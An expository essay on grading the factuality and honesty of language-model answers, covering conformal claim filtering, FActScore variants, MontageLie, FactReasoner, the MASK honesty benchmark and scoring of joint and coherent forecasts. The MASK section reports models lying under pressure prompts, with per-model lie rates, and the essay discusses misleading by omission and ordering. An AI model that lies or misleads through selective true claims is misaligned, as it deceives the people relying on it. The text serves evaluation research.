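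Fable 5.1's net score is 46, so about 22% of its answers must be wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that about 59% of its answers are right and 5% are wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore gets more answers right but makes over four times as many errors. The two would tie if each error lost about half a point. Carbon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more harm than that.

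The hallucination rate rewards abstention even more strongly than factual precision does. Suppose a model has 10 wrong answers and 90 abstentions, for a rate of 10%. If it then answers one of those 90 questions correctly, its rate rises to 10/99, or 10.1%, because the denominator leaves out correct answers. An extra answer never improves the rate, however confident the model is, and a model that never answers has a perfect rate of 0%.

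Artificial Analysis balances accuracy and hallucination in its overall index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate (subtracted from 1) a weight of 5%. Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of about 69%, and it abstains so rarely that each abstention noticeably affects the rate. If it correctly answered one of the questions it now declines, the gain in accuracy and the rise in the hallucination rate would almost exactly cancel out in the index.

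Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In their system card, Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 on public questions from AA-Omniscience. The model abstained less often than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error.

There must therefore have been at least roughly as many extra wrong answers as extra correct ones. The new model is more accurate but has a higher hallucination rate, and the net score doesn't separate these two changes.

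These scores also can't show whether a model knew it was guessing or was sincerely overconfident. Stating a confidence target at least tells the model when not to guess, but the evaluator still has to find out what the model believed.

### Deleting claims until the rest is right

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found a different use for the all-or-nothing standard. The user chooses how often the whole answer must be correct, and the method deletes the least certain claims until what remains meets that standard. It is an application of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a margin of safety. The steps are:

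1. Collect the model's answers to a sample of questions, split them into claims and have people mark which claims are true.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, for example by comparing it with other answers that the model gives to the same question.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that leaves only true claims.
4. Sort these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of answers that may contain an error.
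5. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this cutoff and combine the rest into a text.

With 99 sample answers and α = 0.1, the method uses the 90th cutoff. A new answer also has some lowest cutoff that would leave only true claims, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the sample, this unknown cutoff is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It is therefore among the first 90 with a probability of 90%, and in those cases the deletions remove every false claim. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) gives the general guarantee:

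1 − α ≤ P(everything that remains is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Suppose the claims about the Oslo company have scores of 0.97 for the city, 0.93 for the year, 0.85 for the founders, 0.70 for the public listing and 0.60 for the false headcount. A cutoff just above 0.60 would make the answer correct by deleting only the headcount. If the cutoff set from the sample answers is 0.75, the method also deletes the true claim about the public listing.

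Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on biographies, short factual questions and math problems. They report that it can guarantee correctness for 80–90% of answers while keeping most of the original output. It works with any model, without access to the model's internals, and needs few human-labeled examples.

How much text remains after filtering depends on the length of the answers and on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) report results for a simpler filter that deletes a fixed share of claims and offers no guarantee. For each question, they had the model write ten additional answers and scored each claim by how consistently those answers supported it. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the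 share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. About 54% of the deleted claims must therefore have been true.

Answers in their tests averaged about 25 claims. For an answer of that length, the same percentages give these scores:

| Rule | All 25 claims | Surest half |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | −3 | 7.5 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 11 | 10 |
| F1@25 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
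| All-or-nothing, if errors are independent | Almost 0 | 0.27 |

Whether the filter improved the answer depends on the grading rule. With a penalty of 1 for each false claim, the deletions slightly lower the score because more than half of the deleted claims were true. Even with half the text removed, only about a quarter of the answers would be entirely correct. Guaranteeing a 90% chance that an answer is entirely correct would require removing much more text, unless the remaining errors were concentrated in a few answers.

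### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the sample. If half the questions are about famous companies and half about obscure ones, the method could be right every time for famous companies and only 80% of the time for obscure ones, and still meet a 90% guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if users start asking about something else, or if the developer updates the model without repeating the calibration.

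"Correct" also means only that nothing false remains, so an answer counts as correct even if the claim the user asked for, or every claim, has been removed. The verdicts in step 1 come from human annotators, so any mistakes they make also affect the guarantee.

Deleting one step from a chain of reasoning can leave later steps unsupported, even if they are true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. Its method maps which claims depend on which, and keeps a conclusion only if it also keeps the steps leading to it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* objects that the method assumes someone knows the true dependencies, which may not be true in practice.

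### Combining confidence scores

A reader may want to know how much to trust a whole answer before anyone has checked it. Bouchard and colleagues compared ways of combining the confidence scores of an answer's claims into one number. They used five language models and two sets of questions, one asking for biographies and the other for facts about subjects such as chemical elements and mountains.

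The simple average worked best overall. A geometric mean and an average that weights claims by rank came close, and each kind of alternative did better in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Using the lowest claim score reduced the correlation with factuality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

Bouchard and colleagues measured factuality as the share of true claims, which favors an average. The lowest score might be more useful to a reader who needs every claim to be true. The researchers acknowledge that it may suit high-risk uses, where flagging any doubtful claim matters more than estimating the overall share.

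The scores were better at ranking claims than at giving probabilities. With the best scoring method for each model and set of questions, a true claim outscored a false one between 67% and 80% of the time. Yet most methods' scores differed from the actual share of true claims by more than 10 percentage points on average. Errors that large matter for a confidence target, because a model that should answer only above 75% confidence needs accurate probabilities to apply that cutoff. Conformal factuality can use poorly calibrated scores, since it sets the cutoff from answers that people have already checked. If the scores also rank claims badly, the guarantee still holds, but the method has to delete more true claims to meet it.

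## Can every part be true and the whole dishonest?

A model may leave out a claim because it has low confidence in it, which spares the reader a possible error. It may also leave out a claim it has high confidence in because that claim would change the reader's mind. The two answers can be identical, in which case any rule that grades only the text gives them the same score.

Suppose an investor asks how the Oslo company is doing. The model answers: "Profit doubled last year. The company has 5,000 employees, no debt and customers in 30 countries." All of this is true, but the model leaves out that the extra profit came from selling the headquarters and that the company earned less from its actual business than it did the year before.

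True claims can also mislead through their order. An answer might say, "The company appointed a new chief executive. Its largest customer left, and the share price fell by half." All three events happened, but the appointment came last. Most readers would blame the new chief executive for losses that came before the appointment.

All-or-nothing, per-claim and weighted grading all score an answer from verdicts on the claims it states. If every claim is judged true, the answer gets full marks under all three, whatever the weights. The order of the claims doesn't affect the score, and an omitted claim has no verdict, so a better fact-checker wouldn't catch an answer that misleads through order or omission.

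### True facts about different people

In an example from Chiang and Lee's *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Llama 2 13B was asked for a biography of Dick Hanley and wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football coach of the same name died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%.

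Their alternative, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambiguated"), adds a step before the fact-checking:

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Put claims in the same group if a reader without outside knowledge would think they describe the same person.
3. Find the one Wikipedia page that best fits each group.
4. Count a claim as supported only if its group's page supports it.

The score is still the share of supported claims, but Hanley's two dates no longer both count as supported if one appears only on the swimmer's page and the other only on the coach's.

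Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, 4.6 people per name on average. They gave models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then graded 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
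| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama leads Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but trails by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore, while Tulu was better at keeping the different people separate. ChatGPT usually wrote about each person separately. These models date from 2023 and the names were chosen to confuse them, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to current models. An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but scored them 4 to 8 points higher.

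D-FActScore checks one relation between claims, whether they concern the same person. Chiang and Lee mention another, causation, but did not test it. Their example is that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second does not cause the first. An extractor could handle this sentence by treating the "because" as a separate claim. When only the order of the sentences suggests a cause, as in the chief executive example, there is no causal claim to extract.

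### True events in the wrong order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made up of such stories. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events. A program shuffled the events, and GPT-4o-mini added them one at a time to a new story, each as the next thing that happened. A lie's difficulty depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. Ten events form 45 pairs, so the easiest lies would reverse 36 to 40 of them and the hardest only 3 to 6. Human annotators checked 200 of the lies and found that nearly all changed the story's meaning while keeping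 its events intact.

An evaluator sees the original book or transcript and scores how well a summary matches it. Zheng and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a correct summary scores higher than a misleading one (50% for guessing).

| Evaluator | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
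| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore does no better than guessing, even on stories told almost backwards. GPT-4o-mini, the model it used to check facts, did much better when it read the whole summary. Today's models read far better and would probably improve on that result, but using one to check facts would not help FActScore, because the individual facts are true.

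DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates events from descriptions, checks both, and compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source:

DoveScore = α × (share of events correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions correct)

Here α is the share of claims that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of pairs in the wrong order. DoveScore beats GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary by only one point, and does slightly worse on the hardest lies.

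Because the formula averages over pairs, it also dilutes a decisive reversal, just as an average over claims dilutes a decisive error. In the answer about the chief executive, two of the three pairs are reversed, so the order score is 0.33. If the same three events appeared in a history with seven others in the right order, only two of 45 pairs would be reversed, and the score would be 0.96.

### Judging claims against all the evidence

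Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, also object to judging each claim alone, but their reason is that the evidence for one claim in an answer often bears on another, and sources can contradict each other. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use claim probabilities computed with FactReasoner.

The method treats every claim and every retrieved passage as something that may be true or false. A claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and a passage from a trusted source starts with 99%. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and how the passages relate to one another. The method uses these estimates to compute a final probability for each claim.

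In Marinescu and colleagues' example, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. The first gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor and the second 9 to 1 against, for combined odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. Allowing for the small chance that a passage is wrong raises this to 32%. When a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 59%, and the claim now counts as true.

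On 157 biographies with human labels, FactReasoner reached an F1 score of 0.83 for identifying supported claims, compared with 0.73 for FActScore, when both used Llama 3.1 70B. The gain came from comparing each claim with all the passages retrieved for the answer. A version that compared each claim only with its own passages scored 0.71, and leaving out the links between passages made no difference. On answers without human labels, FactReasoner performed about as well as other methods.

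However, FactReasoner has no direct links between claims, so it does not check whether two claims can be true of the same person or whether one event came before another. For Dick Hanley, the swimmer's page would support the birth date and the coach's page would support the date of death. Searching all the passages for support could even make such mix-ups easier to miss.

### What the reader concludes

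Omission needs a different remedy, because examining the stated claims will not reveal what is missing. A recall measure such as VITAL recall can lower the score if the missing fact is on its reference list. For the Oslo company, someone would have to know about the headquarters sale and add it to the list. F1@K only counts supported claims, so it would give the same credit for the company's postal code as for the sale.

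(Some researchers use "half-truth" for an easier problem. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), it means a correct image description with one false detail added, which per-claim grading can catch.)

An evaluator could also grade the conclusion readers draw. After reading the answer to the investor, most people would say the business is doing better than last year. If the evaluator adds this as a fifth claim and marks it false, the per-claim score falls from 1 to 0.80 and the all-or-nothing score falls to 0. The same step works in the chief executive example. Grading conclusions takes more work than ordinary fact-checking because readers may disagree about what an answer implies, and someone still has to know enough to see that the conclusion is wrong.

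Whether the answer was also dishonest depends on whether the model knew about the sale and expected the investor to draw the wrong conclusion.

### Measuring honesty against belief

The MASK benchmark tests the simpler case, in which a model says something it believes to be false. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as a statement of the US poverty rate in 2020. In a typical example, a system prompt casts the model as a communications officer who must protect a man's reputation by any means necessary, and a user asks whether reports that he committed voter fraud are true.

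To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask about the proposition three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they conclude that the model has no stable belief and do not count its statement as a lie. They skip the belief questions in examples where the prompt supplies the facts. A language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the statement with the belief. The result agreed with labels based on human readings in 86.4% of 150 examples.

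The table gives results for some of the models. Subtracting the percentages of honest answers and lies from 100% gives the share that evaded or had no stable belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no stable belief | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 63.0% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 71.2% |
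| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 35.8% |

MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive and confused answers count as much as honest ones. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B was right about only 23% of the propositions and was openly honest less often than any other model, yet it has the best honesty score in the full results, at 86.9%. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, objects to the score for this reason and proposes ranking models by how often they are honest.

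The same problem affects the finding that larger models are less honest. Small models more often lack a stable belief, so they are counted as lying less often. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no stable belief, the negative correlation between computing power and honesty weakened. It disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs.

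The test checks numbers less strictly than yes-or-no answers, because it asks no indirect questions to confirm the belief and allows a margin in the comparison. According to Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the documentation for a public version of the test, the code widens the bounds of numerical estimates by 5% before checking whether they match, as the original code did. If a model believes that the Oslo company has 5,000 employees, its belief becomes a range from 4,750 to 5,250. A statement of 5,200 becomes a range from 4,940 to 5,460, which overlaps with it. So the model that wrote 5,200 to impress an investor would pass as honest, and would still pass with any inflated figure up to about 5,500.

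Some tolerance makes sense, because a model may say "about 11%" once and "11.4%" later without trying to deceive. A tolerance for honesty, unlike a tolerance for truth, should cover the normal variation in how a model reports its belief, which an evaluator can measure by repeating the neutral question. If the model answers 5,000 every time, then a claim of 5,200 falls outside that variation and is a small lie.

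### Newer results

Scores have risen a lot since early 2025. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3% without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% with it, and the top score is 96.3%. These scores are again the share of responses that were not lies. Scale Labs puts evasion and lack of belief at roughly 25% to 35% of responses for every model, so Claude Sonnet 4 was probably openly honest in 60% to 70% of cases.

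*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, gives MASK scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scores this high leave little room to separate the best models, but the benchmark can still detect a decline, as it did when Anthropic tested the later Mythos 5.1.

In a different test, users build a false assumption into their question. Mythos Preview rejected the assumption 80.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 76.0%. A model can therefore score above 90% on one honesty test and well below that on another.

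Ren and colleagues deliberately left lies of omission out of MASK. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which looks for signs of lying inside the model while it writes, also excludes statements that are misleading but true. It argues that detecting falsehoods alone still catches many of the most important kinds of misbehavior.

### One lie in five

MASK tests one proposition at a time, so it does not need a rule for combining several claims. Grading most real answers does require one, because they make more than one claim. Suppose a model faithfully reports its beliefs about the Oslo company's founders, city, founding year and public listing. It also believes that the company owes $40 million, but tells an investor that there is no debt.

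Per-claim grading gives an honesty rate of 80%, while all-or-nothing grading gives 0, meaning the model lied. *Telling FIBS* uses the all-or-nothing standard, under which a transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model believes that at least one statement in its final response is false.

The 80% is useful for measuring progress. If a change in training reduces the model's lies from three per answer to one, the honesty rate rises from 40% to 80%, while the all-or-nothing score stays at 0. The verdict "lied" is more useful to an investor deciding whether to rely on the answer, or to a company deciding which of its models' transcripts to investigate.

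There is a good argument for treating the one lie as decisive. Models tend to make honest mistakes about things they know little about, but a liar chooses where to lie, and will usually choose the point that matters most. The four sincere statements don't make up for the lie, and may make it more believable because the rest of the answer looks reliable. The average is also easy to inflate. If the model added fifteen sincere statements about the company's history, its honesty rate would be 95%, but the investor would be just as badly deceived. Once the investor knows that the model lied about the debts, they also have less reason to trust the other four claims.

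An all-or-nothing verdict is only as reliable as the evaluator's knowledge of what the model believes. If the test wrongly flags 5% of sincere statements, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly fail 23% of honest five-claim answers. Longer answers also have more chances to fail, so models that write them look worse. The verdict also treats a flattering exaggeration the same as a concealed debt, and once an answer contains one lie, a second doesn't lower its score.

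Ren and colleagues' ten-run measure raises the same dispute over repeated answers. A commenter on their forum post objected that the measure does not separate models that lie rarely from those that lie often. That is true within a single example, where one lie in ten counts the same as ten. But comparing the measure with single-run results helps show how lies are spread across examples. If GPT-4o had the same 44.5% chance of lying in every run of every example, it would have lied at least once in 99.7% of examples. The actual figure was 63.0%, so its lies were concentrated in certain situations. Some of the difference comes from examples where it had no stable belief and so could not be counted as lying.

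The case for treating a lie as decisive is stronger when someone will act on a single answer, provided that a person checks the evidence of what the model believed before accusing it of lying. When comparing models, an evaluator should report the share of answers that contain a lie, along with the number and seriousness of the lies in those answers. With the share alone, a model that hides one debt would get the same score as a model that invents the whole company.

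## How should a probability for several events at once be scored?

A forecast can also cover several events at once. Suppose someone asks whether the Oslo company will open a second office next year and hire 500 people. A model can give one probability that both happen, or a separate probability for each.

If the model gives a 35% chance that both happen, that could reflect a 70% chance for the office and an independent 50% chance for the hiring, or a 35% chance for the office and certainty that the hiring would follow. If they don't both happen, the score doesn't show which part the model misjudged, because "not both" covers three outcomes: only the office, only the hiring, or neither.

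An evaluator can grade each of a model's separate forecasts of 70% and 50% for two events, but the forecasts don't show whether the events tend to happen together. The chance of both could be anywhere from 20% to 50%.

### Better scores without skill

Combining events also changes the Brier score (the squared difference between the probability and the outcome). Take a forecaster who knows only the base rate q, meaning how often events of this kind happen, and always states it. The expected score is

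q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

For independent events with even odds, this gives:

| Events that must all happen | Base rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.03 |

The score for five events is eight times better than the score for one, although the forecaster knows nothing more. The score improves because a low forecast for a rare event is nearly always close to the outcome. With likely events, the score gets worse at first. If each event has a 90% chance, the base-rate forecaster expects a score of 0.09 on one event and 0.15 on two, because the probability that both happen is closer to 50%.

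Comparison with a baseline removes the illusion:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

If the baseline is the base-rate forecast, someone who only states the base rate has a skill of 0 in every row of the table. A forecaster who scores 0.20 on single events and 0.15 on pairs has a skill of 0.20 on both, even though the pair score looks better.

The baseline has to fit the question, though. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus describes a Baseline score on which a chance forecast earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. Chance means 50% on a yes-or-no question, so someone who gives a 25% probability that two independent even-odds events will both happen would earn 19 points on average without any skill. The median score on the site's yes-or-no questions was 17 in November 2023. If the site asked about the same events as one question with four options (both,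 only the first, only the second, neither), chance would mean 25% for each option, and the same forecaster would earn 0.

A good baseline can change how impressive a leaderboard looks. ForecastBench, a benchmark that tests models and people on future events, takes about half of its questions from prediction markets and compares forecasts on them with the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that half of these market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%, where it takes little skill to get a low (good) raw score. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for testing so many forecasters.

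### Scoring the full joint forecast

A full joint forecast gives a probability for each of the four options. The logarithmic score suits such a forecast well. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. Like the Brier score, it is proper.

The probability of two events is a product, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and logarithms turn products into sums:

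ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A)

The other three outcomes work the same way, so the score for the pair always equals the score for A plus the score for B given what happened with A. This split, which the Brier score lacks, lets an evaluator see where a bad forecast went wrong.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a US recession and a record high in the S&P 500 index of American share prices as an example of strongly related events. Suppose the chance of a recession is 25%, and the chance of a record high is 10% if there is a recession and 70% if there isn't. The overall chance of a record high is then 55%. Two forecasters both know the 25% and the 55%, but only one knows the events are linked. The other multiplies the two numbers as if the events were independent.

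| Outcome | Knows the link (correct) | Assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Recession and record high | 2.5% | 13.75% |
| Recession only | 22.5% | 11.25% |
| Record high only | 52.5% | 41.25% |
| Neither | 22.5% | 33.75% |

These are their expected scores under three rules:

| Rule | Knows the link | Assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score of the two separate forecasts | 0.218 | 0.218 |
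| Brier score for "both happen" | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Log score of the full joint forecast | −1.10 | −1.25 |

Averaging the scores for the parts gives the two the same result, because their separate forecasts are identical. An investor who wants to insure against a recession and a weak market happening together would care a lot about the difference.

If there is a recession and no record high, the first forecaster's log score is −1.492 and the second's is −2.185. Both get −1.386 for the recession. For the stock market given the recession, the first gets −0.105 and the second −0.799, so all of the second forecaster's extra loss comes from missing the link between the two events.

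A single question about whether both happen can detect a missing link, but its score doesn't split. If both events happen, the log score is still ln P(A) + ln P(B given A). If they don't, it is

ln(1 − P(A) × P(B given A))

which is not a sum of one term for A and one for B. A third forecaster might give the recession only a 5% chance and a record high during a recession a 50% chance. That also makes 2.5% for both, so this forecaster gets the same score as the first one whatever happens, despite being wrong about each part.

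Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an outcome 0% scores minus infinity if it happens. This is a practical drawback for joint forecasts, because ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combined outcomes, many with tiny probabilities. Metaculus limits the penalty on yes-or-no questions by keeping forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

### The limits that coherence sets

An evaluator can also check whether a model's forecasts fit together, without waiting for the outcome. For any two events,

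P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

and the probability can't be below 0. The upper limit holds because both events can't happen unless each one does. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one happens, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), can't exceed 1.

This gives the range from 20% to 50% for the Oslo company. If a model assigns 50% to the hiring but 55% to both events, and accepts bets at those odds, a trader can exploit it. The trader buys a bet from the model for 50 cents that pays $1 if the hiring happens, and sells the model a bet for 55 cents that pays $1 if both happen. If both happen, the $1 the trader wins on the first bet covers the $1 owed on the second, so the 5-cent difference is a guaranteed profit. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

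Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr reported in 2023 that GPT-4 violated simple rules of this kind, but they used a different ad hoc measure for each rule. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built on this approach with ten checks and a common unit for measuring violations. They worked as follows:

1. They collected questions with known answers, 242 from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles.
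2. GPT-4o turned these into related questions, such as "not A", "A and B" and "B, given A". To avoid odd pairs, such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and only the top 200 of 2,000 candidate combinations stayed in for each check. Another step removed combinations with faulty logic.
3. Each forecasting model answered every question separately.
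4. The researchers treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee.

In step 4, the trader deals with a logarithmic market maker, whose payments follow the log score. If a model gives probability p to an event and r to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

Probabilities of 50% and 60% add up to 110% and yield a profit of 0.01, the smallest profit the researchers counted as a failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is also ten points from 100%, but they yield a profit of 0.057. The same gap produces a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 100%.

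OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, often failed:

| Check | What should hold | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Same probability after rewording | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits above | 24% | 23% |
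| Or | P(A or B) within similar limits | 48% | 48% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

Failure rates on the other three checks were between 30% and 63%. The "and" check looks easy partly because it accepts a range of answers, while most of the others require an exact sum or product. The paraphrase failures suggest that unstable answers caused many of the failures, since a model that changes its forecast when someone rewords the question will also break rules about combinations.

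More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Across models, profit on the conditional check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on website questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the "and" check, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.54. The negation check was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. These figures come from a small number of models, and stronger models are likely to do better on both consistency and accuracy regardless.

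Paleka and colleagues tried to make forecasts more accurate by making them consistent. They had GPT-4o-mini answer several related questions, then replaced its forecasts with consistent ones. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate.

Consistency alone is a poor target, because a model that assigns 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails include the conditional check and a version of it with three events, the two that tracked accuracy best.

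### Newer coherence tests

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on the next day's stock returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about each range and every combination of ranges, 14 events per stock. Instead of checking one rule at a time, they calculated the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked that a bettor could make by betting against the whole set of answers. One model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighboring ranges but 81.7% to the two together, which allowed a guaranteed profit of 1.1 cents per dollar.

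This profit is also the largest amount by which any single forecast must move to reach the nearest coherent set of forecasts. On average, that was 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, presumably because nobody can predict much about tomorrow's returns. The rankings by profit and by Brier score still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

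Questions about two stocks together made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Adding 16 joint events raised the profit used to measure its incoherence by 0.24 cents per dollar, more than the 0.21 cents it averaged on one stock. Adding events can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, and the model's answers were still less coherent on the sets with richer logical links. Naming the company in the prompt also increased incoherence, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold.

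A low profit doesn't make a forecast good. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

### ForecastBench's combination questions

When Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench in 2024, each round had 1,000 questions, and half of them were combination questions. These paired two standard questions and asked for the probability of each of the four possible outcomes. For questions about data series, such as the number of protests in a country, models had to give these probabilities for eight dates, which made 32 forecasts per pair. According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), a full round required about 11,250 forecasts, 9,000 of them for pairs.

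People never answered the combination questions, because expert forecasters' time is expensive. Karger and colleagues multiplied people's forecasts for the individual events, as if the events were independent. The table gives Brier scores for the best model and for two groups of people, one of them superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

| | Standard questions only | With combination questions |
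|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| General public | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Best model | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.130 (GPT-4o) |

The superforecasters' lead over the best model doubled, from 0.026 to 0.054. But the drop in people's scores isn't evidence that they judge pairs well, because even uninformed guesses score lower on pairs. Guessing 25% for each of a pair's four outcomes always scores 0.1875, while guessing 50% on a single event always scores 0.25. The models' scores should have dropped for the same reason. The best model's score rose instead, so the models handled pairs worse than the small increase suggests.

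Multiplying people's forecasts of single events assumes the events are independent, which puts people at a disadvantage when the events are related, as Karger and colleagues note. It also helps people, because multiplied forecasts are always consistent with each other and the models' direct answers may not be. Multiplying the models' forecasts of the single events too would make the comparison fairer and show whether the models were bad at judging pairs or merely inconsistent.

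ForecastBench has since stopped using pairs in new rounds. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's post about the benchmark's relaunch in autumn 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describes rounds of 250 market questions and 250 data questions, all of them standard. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds's guide for new participants, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, gives the same numbers, and Dominus still found them in August 2026. Neither post explains the change. Plausible reasons are the work of collecting 9,000 extra forecasts per model and the lack of human answers.

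The change limits what newer results can show. Dominus cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, that concluded models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. That parity is on single events, so it doesn't show whether models have caught up in judging how events are related. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment similarly complains that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its point is correct.

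### Averaging over subquestions

The old pairs remain in ForecastBench's data, so researchers who use them have to decide how much they count. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They treat each outcome of a pair as a subquestion and score a question by the average squared error over its subquestions:

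question score = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₛ²) / s

where s is the number of subquestions and e is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A standard question has s = 1. The overall score is the average over questions, so a pair counts as much as a single event.

Their data contain 8,556 questions and 22,162 subquestions. If every pair has four subquestions, about 4,500 of the questions are pairs. These pairs carry 53% of the weight when each question counts equally and 82% when each subquestion does. Peng and colleagues weight subquestions equally in their calibration measure, which tests whether events with a forecast of, for example, 70% happen about 70% of the time. Pairs therefore influence their calibration results more than their accuracy results.

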